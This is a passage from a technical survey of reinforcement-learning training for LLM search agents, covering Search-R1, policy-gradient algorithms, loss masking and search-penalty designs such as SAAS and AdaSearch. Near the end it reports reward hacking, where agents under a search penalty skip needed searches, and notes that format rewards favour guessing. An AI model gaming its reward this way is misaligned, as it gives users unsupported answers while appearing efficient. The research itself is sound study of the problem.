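verl's *Agent Loop* (2025) gives each attempt its own loop instead. Suppose one attempt makes a one-second search followed by a five-second search, and another makes them in the opposite order. Moving together, they spend ten seconds on searching, because each turn takes five. With separate loops they spend six. However, an update that uses the whole batch still has to wait for the slowest attempt.

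These delays add up over hundreds of training steps. RLinf's *Reinforcement Learning Training of Search-R1* reports 133 seconds per step for the original code with a three-billion-parameter model, and a 55% speedup with RLinf's version. Tang and colleagues needed about 28 hours for 331 steps on eight H100 processors, or about five minutes per step. Both step times include text generation and model updates as well as searches.

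### Who decides when to stop?

A model that decides for itself when to stop searching can adapt the length of a search to what it finds, but it may never answer. Search-R1 limits the number of actions and does not mention the limit in the prompt. The limit ensures that each attempt ends, but the attempt may end without an answer, and the limit can cut off searches that the agent needs. When Verma raised the limit to four turns for a four-billion-parameter agent, accuracy on multi-hop questions rose by about 15 points.

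Developers can also use the reward to influence when the agent stops. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* bases a tenth of the reward on the number of tool calls, and this part reaches its maximum at three calls. This discourages the agent from answering too early, but it also rewards calls that do not help.

Another option is to tell the model how many searches it may make. The blog post on Search-R1 compared three-billion-parameter models trained with and without a stated limit of three searches. Scores are EM percentages averaged over six datasets.

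| Training data and algorithm | Searches, limit hidden | Searches, limit stated | EM, limit hidden | EM, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GRPO | 1.40 | 1.55 | 34.2 | 35.4 |
| HotpotQA, PPO | 3.98 | 1.80 | 40.3 | 32.9 |
| Natural Questions, GRPO | 1.14 | 1.58 | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| Natural Questions, PPO | 3.67 | 2.24 | 35.6 | 35.9 |

Stating the limit moved every model towards about two searches. Three of the scores changed little, but the fourth fell by more than seven points. A stated budget lets the model plan, but does not ensure that it plans well or keeps to the limit. The averages above three searches also suggest that the real limit was higher. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* attributes these averages to several searches in one turn, but the released code allows four turns of searching before the final response, which would be enough to produce them.

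A second model can instead act as a judge, examining the evidence after each search and signaling to the harness whether to continue. Park, Cho and Lee's controller, described above, works this way. A judge can stop the agent from answering too early, which a maximum budget cannot do. However, the judge may be wrong, it adds computation to every turn, and it needs a hard limit of its own in case it never signals a stop.

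The harness can also remove every action except answering. Hsu and colleagues give PI-SERINI 300 seconds per question. After 210 seconds, the harness blocks all three tools and prompts the agent to answer from the evidence it has. If the agent has not answered by 300 seconds, the harness ends the run and records a timeout. With a time limit, the number of searches also depends on server speed.

The extra response in Search-R1's released code works similarly, but the limit is in turns instead of seconds. A harness could also write the opening answer tag itself, so that whatever the model writes next counts as its answer. That answer may still have no evidence behind it. With the format reward in the table above, a wrong guess in the right format gets 0.4 and no answer gets 0, so training favours guessing.

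## How does a score for the final answer shape earlier choices?

An outcome reward gives each attempt a single score, which training uses to change the probability of every query and every sentence of reasoning that led to the answer. Policy-gradient algorithms make the choices in a high-scoring attempt more likely and, in most versions, the choices in a low-scoring attempt less likely. The algorithm adjusts good and bad queries in the same attempt in much the same way, so it needs many attempts to distinguish them.

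### The training objective

Jin and colleagues train Search-R1 to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref).

Here *x* is a training question, *y* is a complete attempt, including the retrieved passages, and *r* is the EM of the final answer. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is meant to keep training stable. It measures how far the trained model π has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy from before training. It is the average, over attempts, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give the text.

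Search-R1 uses β = 0.001, a weak restraint. If training makes a query four times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is 0.001 × ln 4, or about 0.0014, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Penalties add up over a long attempt. If 300 tokens each become twice as likely, the total penalty is about 0.21.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Leaving the KL term aside, it changes the model's weights in the direction

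∇*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*) Σₜ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)],

where the sum covers the tokens that the model wrote. Each ∇ log π term points in the direction that makes one token more likely, and the score determines how far the weights move. With EM as the score, a correct attempt makes all of its tokens more likely and a wrong attempt changes nothing.

The probability of an attempt also depends on which passages the search engine returns. But the model's weights do not affect what the engine returns for a given query, so those factors drop out of the gradient. The search engine can therefore be any program, even a non-differentiable one.

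Training makes an early choice more likely if it leads to correct answers more often than the alternatives do. Suppose a model starts with a search in half of its attempts at a question and answers from memory in the other half. It answers correctly in 60% of the attempts that start with a search and in 20% of the others. Out of 100 attempts, that makes 30 correct answers with a search and 10 from memory. REINFORCE strengthens both choices, but it strengthens searching three times as often. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, searching becomes more likely and answering from memory less likely.

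Most versions subtract a baseline from the score to get the advantage. If the baseline is 0.4, the model's average score on this question, a correct attempt has an advantage of +0.6 and a wrong one −0.4. The advantages then add up to 30 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.4 = +10 for searching and 10 × 0.6 − 40 × 0.4 = −10 for answering from memory. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, but a good baseline makes individual updates less noisy, so the model needs fewer attempts to learn.

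### PPO and its critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic, a second language model that learns to predict the final reward from the text so far. With Search-R1's settings, and ignoring the KL penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token.

For the question about Ruth Scurr's husband, suppose the critic predicts a final score of 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after the agent finds John Dunn's name, and 0.9 after it reads where he studied. If the agent answers correctly, the first query gets an advantage of +0.7, the second +0.5 and the answer +0.1. If it answers wrongly, they get −0.3, −0.5 and −0.9. PPO therefore penalises the mistaken answer most, but it also penalises the two queries, even though they worked.

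PPO also limits each update. It compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that produced the attempt:

ρ = π_new / π_old.

For each token it then maximises

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*),

where *A* is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. Search-R1 uses ε = 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.60 brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, the limit is 0.40. Search-R1 splits each batch of 512 attempts into two halves and updates the model after each, so the second half comes from a model that has already changed slightly.

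### GRPO and one worked group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but has no critic. It samples several attempts at the same question and compares them with each other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, give the advantage of attempt *i* as

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

with both statistics taken over the group. Search-R1 and ReSearch both use groups of five. The table shows an invented group for the Scurr question, with the reference answer "King's College, Cambridge".

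| Attempt | What the agent did | EM | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched "Ruth Scurr husband university", then "John Dunn education", and answered correctly | 1 | +2 |
| 2 | Answered "Oxford" from memory | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Made the first search and guessed "Trinity College, Cambridge" | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Made the first search, then searched "John Dunn" and read about a different man | 0 | −0.5 |
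| 5 | Made the same two searches as attempt 1, but answered "King's College" | 0 | −0.5 |

If one of five attempts is correct and scores 1, and the other four score 0, the mean score is 1/5 = 0.2. The variance is (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²)/5 = 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. GRPO applies each attempt's result to every token the model wrote in that attempt.

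Adding up the advantages shows what the group teaches. The first search occurs in attempts 1, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 2 − 3 × 0.5 = +0.5. The query "John Dunn education" occurs in attempts 1 and 5 and collects +1.5. The vaguer query "John Dunn" and the answer from memory each collect −0.5. So the group favours searching first and favours the better second query even more, although the program never scored a query. (Search-R1 also averages over the tokens in each attempt, which gives each token in a long attempt less weight. These sums ignore that.)

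A score for the final answer is a crude signal. In the same group, both searches in attempt 5 were as good as those in attempt 1, and the agent lost the reward only because a shortened name counts as wrong under exact match (EM). Many researchers have since tried to score individual steps instead.

The size of the advantage depends on how hard the question is for the current model. If four of the five attempts are correct, each gets +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. If all five get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

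### Why training skips the retrieved text

If GRPO applied an advantage of +2 to all of attempt 1, including the retrieved passages, it would also make the model more likely to write the Wikipedia sentence about Scurr's marriage. Passages are much longer than queries, so most of the update could come from text the model did not write.

Loss masking keeps retrieved text out of the loss. The program gives each token a 1 if the model wrote it and a 0 if the harness inserted it, and only tokens with a 1 count towards the loss. The retrieved passages stay in the context, so the model can still use them. The formula for REINFORCE shows that the correct gradient has no term for retrieved text.

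Jin and colleagues trained the same models with and without the mask. The seven-billion-parameter base model averaged 43.1 EM over the seven test datasets with the mask and 34.3 without it, and the mask helped on every dataset. The three-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3 with the mask and 26.2 without it, although the unmasked version did slightly better on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The larger model still learned something without the mask, since it scored above the 30.4 that an untrained model reaches with a single retrieval.

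The mask is easy to get wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends building it piece by piece as the attempt grows, and checking in code that it is as long as the text and not all zeros. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) sets the mask by each message's role instead of its position in the text, and also applies the mask to the KL term.

### What Search-R1 learned

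Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 for 500 steps on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using PPO by default. The table compares EM percentages for the seven-billion-parameter base model and two baselines. The first baseline is the single retrieval described earlier. The second learned to reason by reinforcement learning on the same questions but had no search tool.

| Dataset | One retrieval, no training | Reinforcement learning, no search | Search-R1 |
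|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 29.7 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | 39.2 | 20.2 | 45.7 |
| HotpotQA | 29.9 | 24.2 | 43.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | 5.8 | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | 20.8 | 29.6 | 43.2 |
| Average | 30.4 | 27.6 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 scored 13 to 22 points higher than a single-retrieval baseline on the multi-hop datasets, including three it had not been trained on, and 5 to 13 points higher on the others. A 14-billion-parameter version averaged 47.9.

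Not all of these gains come from better searching. Reinforcement learning without a search tool raised the average from 18.1 to 27.6, so 9.5 points came from better use of memory and from wording answers the way EM requires. The single-retrieval baseline had no such training, and Jin and colleagues did not include a fairer comparison, a model trained by reinforcement learning with one fixed retrieval.

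The smaller model learned much less. The three-billion-parameter base model scored 30.3, compared with 27.0 for a single retrieval. On Bamboogle it scored 8.8, while the version trained without search scored 22.4.

In the first 100 training steps, the seven-billion-parameter model mainly dropped filler words, and its reward rose only slightly. After that, it searched more often, its attempts became longer because they contained more passages, and its reward rose much faster.

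In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the question is where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. The model trained without search wrongly named Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 looked up the fragrance, found Britney Spears, and then found that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It then searched a third time, for the location of McComb, which it already had. Jin and colleagues describe this as self-verification. It could equally be a habit that persisted through training because extra searches don't lower the score.

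ReSearch, from the same month, reached similar results with a different training setup. Chen and colleagues used GRPO, rewarded F1 instead of EM, and gave 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer with an F1 of 0. They trained only on 19,938 MuSiQue questions and retrieved five passages per search. Their seven-billion-parameter base model averaged 37.5 on the four multi-hop datasets, compared with 36.1 for Search-R1. The number of searches again grew throughout training. Chen and colleagues also show an attempt in which the model rewrote its query because the results were about the wrong person. They attribute this behaviour to reinforcement learning, but a single example cannot show how often the model did the same before training.

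### PPO, GRPO or REINFORCE?

Jin and colleagues found that PPO was more stable than GRPO but learned more slowly, because its critic first has to become accurate. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, adding REINFORCE and using a prompt with no instruction to reason before acting. The table gives average EM, with the 2026 results in the last two rows.

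| Model and reward | PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, EM | 43.1 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| 7B instruction-tuned, EM | 38.5 | 39.6 | not run |
| 3B base, EM | 30.3 | 31.2 | not run |
| 3B instruction-tuned, EM | 32.5 | 33.6 | not run |
| 7B base, EM and format | 43.4 | 42.0 | not run |
| 7B, EM, shorter prompt | 42.2 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| 3B, EM, shorter prompt | 29.7 | 31.5 | 32.8 |

PPO's eight-point lead in the first row looks like an exception. GRPO is about a point ahead in the next three rows, and a format reward closes most of the gap for the 7B base model. GRPO is also prone to collapse during long runs. When that happened, Jin and colleagues tested the last version saved before the collapse, so some of GRPO's scores may reflect less training.

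The 41.0 for REINFORCE comes from a test of group size. Jin and colleagues treat GRPO with a group of one as REINFORCE, since there is no other attempt to compare with. The advantage formula as written would then give 0 divided by 0, so the program has to use the raw score instead. Training with groups of three scored 36.3, and with groups of five 35.0. With larger groups, the model learned faster but training was more likely to collapse.

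In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the three 7B agents scored within 1.5 points of each other, but the REINFORCE agent averaged 1.35 searches per question, the GRPO agent 1.44 and the PPO agent 1.97. The PPO agent made about two searches even for single-fact questions, for which the other two usually made one. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic has trouble learning from a reward that comes only at the end, and so fails to discourage redundant searches. All the 3B agents ended up making one search per question, whichever algorithm trained them.

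### Rewards beyond a correct answer

In their May 2025 follow-up, Jin and colleagues tested whether additional rewards help. The format reward described earlier raised the EM of base models by 4.0 points on average, compared with 0.1 for instruction-tuned models. Increasing the format reward sped up learning, but making it too large lowered the final score, probably because training then favored the format over the answer.

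They also tried rewarding the agent for retrieving useful passages. If it gave a wrong answer in the right format, it earned an extra 0.1 when the retrieved text contained the reference answer.

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B base, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B base, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B base, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

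The reward lowered three of the four scores, and larger versions of it did more harm. But this test covers only one crude way of scoring a search. The reference answer can appear in a passage by chance, and the first search in the Scurr example would get no reward because it returns only the husband's name.

Jin and colleagues argue that the retrieval reward is unnecessary because the outcome reward already teaches the model to write effective queries. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. They trained Qwen3-8B with Search-R1's outcome reward, then had the untrained model write the next query from the same search histories. The trained model's queries found 37.2% of the supporting documents and the untrained model's found 41.7%, so a higher answer score does not show that each query has improved. The trained model's searches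 were less repetitive, with 4.2% of their results overlapping with earlier ones, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model.

Under F1, attempt 5 in the worked group would earn 0.8 instead of 0. But when Xu and colleagues trained a 7B model with PPO, replacing the EM reward with F1 lowered average EM from 42.2 to 39.1. During the F1 run, the model increasingly gave no answer. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both score 0, but that is also true under EM, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Subtracting 0.1 for an attempt without a search and 0.1 for one without an answer raised EM to 42.9.

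### The starting model and the search engine

Jin and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B with a model of the same size that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The reasoning model rarely made a valid search early in training, so it had few successful searches to reinforce. With PPO, it learned slowly and reached an average EM of 34.4, compared with 43.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. With GRPO, its training collapsed and it scored 10.0, compared with 42.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The gap was smaller with 14-billion-parameter models.

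The number of training questions also matters, although 1,000 worked nearly as well as 10,000. With PPO, the 3B base model scored 14.3 after training on one question, 29.5 with 100, 37.3 with 1,000 and 38.4 with 10,000. Training on one question did not lead to any meaningful searching.

Jin and colleagues then trained the 7B base model with four search engines, testing each agent with the engine it had trained on.

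| Search engine | Searching during training | Average EM |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | Soon stopped | 24.1 |
| BM25 | Rose steadily | 35.2 |
| E5, approximate | Settled at a moderate level | 37.9 |
| E5, exact | Settled at a moderate level | 43.0 |

If the search tool returns random passages, a search cannot add evidence, but it can distract the model and use up its turns. Attempts without a search therefore score slightly higher than the rest of their batch, and the model learns to stop searching. In the earlier experiment where the search tool returned nothing, however, one model searched more. Empty results may do less harm than misleading ones, in which case the reward would do little to discourage searching.

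BM25 had the opposite effect to random passages. Its results were useful but often incomplete, so further searches paid off.

The scores in the table partly reflect the search engine used in the test. On Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 28.0 when tested with BM25 and 42.4 when tested with exact E5, which matched the agent trained with exact E5. When both were tested with Google, the BM25-trained agent scored 49.6 and the E5-trained agent scored 56.0. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, but these results suggest that an agent trained with a weak engine can still make good use of a better one.

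An agent can stop searching even when its search results aren't random. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a system in which one agent learned to search from an outcome reward. The share of test runs without any search rose from 0.5% at training step 300 to 100% at step 400. The exact-match score fell from 26.0 to 21.8, while the share of runs that produced a final answer rose from 50% to 99%. Once an agent has stopped searching, it produces no successful searches for training to reinforce.

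### What later work changed

Search-R1 became the usual starting point for later work, according to *HindSearch* (2026), but Xu and colleagues could not fully reproduce its results. Their copy of the 7B agent averaged 40.3 instead of the original 43.1, and they mention that another group also fell short. Dropping the instruction to reason first raised the score to 42.2. Combining the shorter prompt, REINFORCE and the F1 reward with penalties raised it to 44.2.

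Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, which came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. With Search-R1's method, the model still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. For 831 of them, every attempt in the group was correct, so the advantages were 0. The other 866 groups contained both right and wrong answers and therefore changed the model. Many of these correct answers were probably guesses from memory, although a different passage may sometimes have contained the answer. In the mixed groups, an outcome reward can make the model more likely to repeat a useless search because a lucky guess followed it.

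Adding the missing documents before training raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the unanswerable questions, scores after training with the original corpus and with the completed one were within about a point of each other. Search-R1 was trained on other questions, so the share affected may have been different.

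The format of the model's search calls also made a large difference. With the same outcome reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.5 over five datasets when it used the structured function calls it could already make, but 42.4 with Search-R1's tags. In three of five settings, training with the plain outcome reward scored higher than all three more complicated methods that Zhao and colleagues tried.

### A proof in a simpler world

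These experiments show that an outcome reward often works, but not why. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a reward can teach a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to search a hidden tree. Each node has either *k* children or none, and one of the childless nodes, called leaves, is the goal. At every step the agent observes which node it is at and whether that node is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move down to a child or back up to the parent. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the attempt ends if the agent makes an impossible move or repeats an action at the same node.

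Depth-first search is a good strategy here. The agent follows one branch to its end, backs up after a failure and tries the next branch. Yang and colleagues first construct a transformer that does this with two attention heads, the parts of the network that retrieve information from earlier in the input. One head finds the children the agent has already tried and makes it less likely to choose them again. The other uses the current node's label to make backing up more likely at a wrong leaf. Once the agent has tried every child of a node, backing up becomes the most likely action.

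They then prove that policy-gradient training can find this solution, starting with all weights at zero and using only the final reward. After a first stage of training on one-level trees, the agent succeeds on such trees almost every time, but its success rate on trees with *l* levels is at most on the order of 1/*k*^(*l*−1), because it does not reliably back up from an internal node. After a second stage on two-level trees, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on any tree up to a chosen depth *L*, wherever the goal is, for any small error ε the researchers choose. The bound on the training needed in the second stage grows in proportion to *k*^*L*, so the guarantee requires much more training for deep trees.

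The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The goal is equally likely to lie down each branch.
- The vectors that represent the nodes are all perpendicular, and so are those for the actions and those for the labels, so no node resembles another.
- The training algorithm uses the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from sampled attempts.
- The number of children and the pool of possible nodes are sufficiently large, and the updates are sufficiently small.
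- The attention mechanism is simplified, and the second stage trains only one of the network's weight matrices.

In a simulation with three children per node and sampled attempts, training also worked, although it took about 50,000 updates of 256 attempts each.

Yang and colleagues also study trees in which some branches are more likely to contain the goal. They prove that a discount factor slightly below 1 makes it optimal to try the most likely branch first, and that their transformer can carry out this strategy. They show only by simulation that training finds it.

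This result comes from a much different setting from that of Search-R1, which starts from a pretrained language model and can write any query. On the tree, repeating an action ends the attempt, so the reward quickly discourages repetition, whereas a search agent that repeats a query usually loses only a turn. The agent on the tree also cannot answer from memory and does not write queries. It does not have to judge when it has enough evidence, because the environment labels the goal and ends the attempt there.

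## When does a trained agent search instead of using its memory?

An agent rewarded only for its final answers tends to search on nearly every question, even when it already knows the answer. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Jin and colleagues' published seven-billion-parameter agent on the seven usual datasets, and it searched on every question. When they had the same model answer from memory alone, it got 27.6% of the questions right. The model had only one try at each question, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but many of the searches were probably unnecessary.

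Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained an agent from scratch with an outcome reward. By training step 50, the agent searched in almost every attempt. Redundant searches, made after it had already found enough evidence, rose to about half of all searches.

The reward helps explain both trends. Searching raises the agent's reward on the many questions it can't answer from memory, so training makes it more likely to start with a search. The habit then carries over to easy questions, where searching rarely lowers the reward.

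Needless searches can lead an agent to wrong answers. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) retested an agent at training step 240 on questions it had answered correctly at step 20 with at most two searches. The agent searched more than before, and it got some of the questions wrong because the retrieved passages misled it.

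### Scoring the decision to search

Lin and colleagues measure whether an agent skips the right searches, which the number of searches doesn't show. They treat each question as a yes-or-no decision about whether to search. A question needs a search unless the model's answer from memory is correct. Precision *P* is the share of answers given without a search that are correct. Recall *R* is the share of questions the agent could answer from memory that it does answer without a search. The search-decision F1 combines the two with the same formula as the F1 for answers.

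Suppose an agent can answer 28 of 100 questions correctly from memory. It answers 30 without searching and gets 20 of those right. Its precision *P* is 20/30 = 0.67, its recall *R* is 20/28 = 0.71, and its score is 0.69. An agent that always searches has a recall of 0 and scores 0.

This measure is lenient towards agents that search too little, because it gives no credit for necessary searches. By the formula, a three-billion-parameter model with no search tool would average about 36 out of 100 on the seven datasets, although it answers far fewer questions correctly than an agent that always searches. (Lin and colleagues list 23.1 for this model, but that is its exact-match score.) They also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct decisions on questions that need a search and the share on questions that don't, so always searching and never searching both score 50. Both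 measures depend on what the model remembers, so scores are comparable only between agents trained from the same model.

### Why a fixed price per search fails

The obvious remedy is to penalize each search, as in the search-or-answer rule described earlier. Lin and colleagues tried this with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A correct answer after *N* searches received a reward of 1 − λ*N*, where λ is the penalty per search, and a wrong answer received 0. The last two columns of the table show precision and recall as defined above.

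| Price λ | Searches per question | EM | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Search-R1) | 1.64 | 38.1 | too few cases | 0.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 33.2 | 36.1 | 76.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 81.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 32.1 | 35.9 | 85.6 |

Even the smallest search penalty halved the number of searches and lowered exact match (EM) by about five points. When the agent answered without searching, it was right only 36% of the time. Lin and colleagues also tested the agent on questions from the CoCoNot test set whose answers nobody knows, for which it should at least look for evidence. With a penalty of 0.05, it searched on 43.3% of them, compared with 98.5% for Search-R1. The penalty was meant to reduce needless searches, but the agent also skipped searches it needed. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

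A perfect learner would not do this, because on these datasets a search often raises the chance of a correct answer by much more than the 0.05 penalty for searching. The problem must therefore come partly from how training uses the penalty.

One possible cause is GRPO's advantage formula. Suppose all five attempts at an easy question are correct, four with one search and one from memory. If each search carries a penalty of 0.05, the four that searched get a reward of 0.95 and the one from memory gets 1. The mean is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the attempt from memory gets an advantage of (1 − 0.96)/0.02 = +2 and the others get −0.5. These are the same advantages as in the earlier group with one correct answer and four wrong ones. The size of the penalty cancels out of the calculation, so even a tiny penalty discourages searching on easy questions as strongly as wrong answers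 were discouraged in that group. The model may then stop searching on similar-looking questions that it cannot answer from memory. This would also explain why raising the penalty fivefold changed so little.

Penalizing searches in wrong attempts too would make things worse. If every attempt at a hard question fails, the attempt with the fewest searches gets the highest reward, so the agent learns to stop searching on the questions that need it.

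The set of questions an agent can answer without searching also changes during training. Tang and colleagues found that their model could answer 12.7% of questions without a search at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300. A designer who decides before training which questions should carry a search penalty will therefore be wrong about many of them later. When they applied a fixed penalty, the number of searches fell sharply, accuracy stayed below that of an agent trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

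### Comparing attempts with and without search

Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, re-estimates the boundary for each question during training. The current model attempts the question eight times, four without the search tool and four with it. The number of correct answers in each group determines the penalty.

| Class of question | Search off | Search on | Penalty for *N* searches |
|---|---|---|---|
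| No search needed | At least 2 of 4 correct | Any result | 0.05*N* |
| Search needed | None correct | At least 1 of 4 correct | 0.05 × max(0, *N* − *N*_min) |
| Undetermined | Any other combination | Any other combination | 0 |

Here *N*_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt with search on. The total reward is the answer's F1 minus the penalty. The penalty applies only if F1 = 1, so an agent can't gain by skipping the search and guessing wrong.

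Suppose all four attempts to answer the question about Ruth Scurr's husband from memory fail. With search on, two attempts succeed after two searches, one succeeds after four, and one fails after three. *N*_min is then 2, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0 if the wrong answer shares no words with the reference. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.65, +0.65, +0.42 and −1.72. Without the penalty, each correct attempt would get +0.58. The agent learns to prefer the correct attempts with fewer searches, but the one with four searches still gets a positive advantage.

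SAAS calculates advantages separately for the attempts with and without search, because their typical rewards differ. The attempts without search also train the model to answer from memory.

As a side effect, the formula can reward a partly correct answer more than a perfect one. An answer with an F1 of 0.8 keeps its full reward no matter how often the agent searched, while a perfect answer after five needless searches gets only 0.75.

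The threshold of two correct answers protects against lucky guesses. If a model's memory is right one time in five, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 59%, but the chance of at least two is 18%. With a three-billion-parameter model, lowering the threshold to one reduced average accuracy from 45.8% to 43.1%. Raising it to three or four also reduced accuracy, to 43.7% and 43.0% respectively. Tang and colleagues attribute this to less stable classification, but a higher threshold should penalise fewer searches. Some of the difference in accuracy may be ordinary variation between training runs.

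Training has two stages. In the first, the agent receives only the F1 reward, so that it can learn to use the search tool. The second adds the penalties once the agent's validation score stops improving. In the three-billion-parameter run, the average number of searches then fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while F1 dipped slightly and recovered. Applying the penalties from the start gave 40.9% accuracy with 0.95 searches per question, compared with 45.8% and 1.13 for two-stage training. Using a boundary measured once, before training, gave 42.8% accuracy with 1.07 searches.

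Chen and colleagues also compare attempts with and without search, but they leave the reward unchanged. Their method, AKBE, adds to the usual GRPO update by training the model to imitate one correct attempt per question. It picks a correct attempt from memory if there is one, and otherwise the correct attempt with the fewest searches. If every attempt fails, it picks none.

With Qwen3-4B, AKBE reduced the searches per multi-hop question from 3.16 to 2.60 and raised EM from 45.4 to 46.8. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples of necessary searches, the agent made only 2.15 searches per question and EM fell to 43.6, below the ordinary agent's 45.4. Accuracy also fell sharply when the weight on imitation exceeded 0.2, possibly because AKBE treats a search as unnecessary if just one of eight attempts from memory succeeds. A model that guesses right one time in five would succeed at least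 once in eight attempts 83% of the time.

### Deciding before the attempt begins

Lin and colleagues' AdaSearch avoids the need for a search penalty by separating the decision to search from answering. In the first stage, one model trains under two prompts, one that requires it to answer from memory and one that lets it search. The reward under both prompts depends only on exact match (EM), and GRPO compares each attempt only with others made under the same prompt.

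The second stage trains the model to decide whether to search or answer from memory. The model from the first stage answers each training question several times from memory. The question is labelled "yes" (memory is enough) if at least half of the answers contain a reference answer, and "no" otherwise. The model then learns by GRPO to reason about its own knowledge and output "yes" or "no", with a reward of 1 for matching the label. When the finished agent receives a new question, it first makes this decision, then starts over with either the memory prompt or the search prompt.

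The three-billion-parameter Qwen agent averaged 1.08 searches per question, compared with 1.64 for Search-R1, but its exact-match score (EM) was lower, at 36.0 compared with 38.1. Of the questions it could answer from memory, it answered 68.8% without searching. When it didn't search, its answers were right 45.1% of the time, compared with 36.1% for the agent with a search penalty of 0.05. Its balanced accuracy was 76.3, the highest of the methods Lin and colleagues compared.

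Deciding separately whether to search also makes the decision easier to inspect. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether the agent in each attempt reasoned explicitly about its own knowledge and clearly concluded whether that knowledge was enough. AdaSearch did so in 44.2% of attempts and Search-R1 in 7.4%. However, the agent's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

Separating the decision has drawbacks. An agent that chooses memory cannot search if it becomes unsure halfway through, and an agent that chooses to search has no incentive to stop early. Lin and colleagues also came close with a simpler method, training a model in one stage with a bonus for searching when the starting model had failed to answer from memory and for not searching when it had succeeded. A bonus of 0.5 gave an EM of 34.1, while a bonus of 0.1 gave an EM of 36.2, slightly above AdaSearch's,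 with 1.12 searches. AdaSearch had a higher search-decision F1, at 54.0 compared with 49.5.

### Other ways to reward restraint

OTC sets a different penalty for searching on each question. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that is highest when the agent matches the fewest searches recorded for that question during training, and lower when it uses more. A wrong answer earns 0. One lucky answer from memory can set the recorded minimum to zero, and any search on that question then reduces the reward for a correct answer.

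When Chen and colleagues retrained OTC on Qwen2.5-7B, the agent lost accuracy mainly on questions that needed several searches. On multi-hop questions, OTC cut searches per question from 3.77 to 1.56, and exact match (EM) fell from 43.2 to 40.7. On single-fact questions, EM hardly changed, at 53.9 compared with 54.0.

IKEA is meant to prevent this by giving a small reward for searching when the answer is wrong. In Lin and colleagues' version, which allows at most three searches, a correct answer earns 1.2 without a search, 1.13 with one and 1.0 with three. A wrong answer earns 0 without a search and 0.05 with at least one. An agent that can't answer correctly from memory therefore earns more by searching, even if its answer is still wrong. With the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, IKEA reached an EM of 35.3 with 0.88 searches, better than the simple search penalty but below AdaSearch.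 The result depended heavily on the training settings. With IKEA's original settings, the search-decision F1 was 12.4 instead of 47.6, and Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent had not trained for long enough.

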